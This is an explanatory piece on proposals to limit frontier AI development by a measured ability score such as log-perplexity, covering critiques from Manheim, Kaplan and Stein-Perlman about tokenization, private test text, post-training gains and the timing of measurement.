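OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of training. Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while more recent models score below 0.8. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't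 know what they will be.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms don't change the meaning of a score. If the limit is a score of 0.70, a developer whose new method reaches it with a tenth of the operations still has to stop there. A regulator therefore doesn't have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, as it does with a falling cap on operations.

Setting the limit by measured ability doesn't make it any harder to break. At the rates used for the falling cap, the cost of reaching a given score falls 4.2-fold a year, so a score that costs $1.4 billion to reach today would cost $4.5 million in four years. The number of actors to watch would grow as quickly as it does under a cap that is lowered as algorithms improve. An inspector also can't tell from a small cluster how well the model inside it predicts text. Pachocki proposes an agreement among a few leading developers, which postpones this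 problem for as long as nobody else can get close to the limit.

### Comparing scores between companies

David Manheim objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that the scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the average score looks better.

Suppose one model splits a text into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 on it. Another model splits the text into 1,800 tokens but assigns it the same probability. Both models give the text a total negative log-probability of 1,300 × 0.80 = 1,040, so the second model's log-perplexity, which is the average per token, is 1,040 / 1,800 ≈ 0.58. A law that banned models with a log-perplexity below 0.70 would ban the second model and allow the first, although they predict the text equally well.

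OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. They are right about the adjustment, because a regulator can divide the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the text has 6,000 characters, both models get 0.17. Manheim's complaint is partly about courtesy, since a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

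The choice of test text is a harder problem. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's curve on 4 December and pointed out that each company measures its models on its own private code. Some code is more predictable than other code, so the scores aren't comparable even per character. A shared text would solve this only while it stayed out of everyone's training data, so an independent body would probably have to keep it secret and test unreleased models itself. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post mentions outside checks but OpenAI's essays don't.

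A developer could also make the score worse on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity without much reducing the abilities that matter. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could sabotage its result on a known dataset.

### Ability that appears after the score

The score describes a model at the end of pre-training, before the later stages that teach it to reason and carry out tasks. To show how much those stages can add, Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A limit on the score would have treated the two models alike because their loss is almost the same, about 0.904, but they are rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

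Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and that this might be more dangerous. Stein-Perlman and Manheim agree that a limit has to cover the later stages too. Stein-Perlman adds that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while their models stayed under the limit, so he prefers limits on research compute. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include tests of finished models, but the developers would still have to choose the tests.

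Timing is also a problem, because a model's ability, unlike its training compute, becomes known only during or after training. Perplexity is better than most tests here, because a developer can measure it throughout the run and stop at the limit. The developer can also forecast it from smaller runs, since loss usually falls along a smooth curve. But the window that worries Pachocki is so narrow that a 3% error in the forecast is enough to span it.

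Tests of particular abilities, such as hacking, come later still. By the time a company learns that its model has exceeded the limit, the model exists and someone can steal it. The company may not have meant to exceed the limit. A law could require it to delete the model, but deletion would be as hard to verify as under Miotti's treaty.

The AI Futures Project gives measured ability a smaller role. Under its second option, the government would track the leading models with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. It would use the results to adjust the shares of compute that companies have to reserve for customers and safety. A measurement error would make the shares too high or too low until the next adjustment, but no company would break the law because of a surprising test result.
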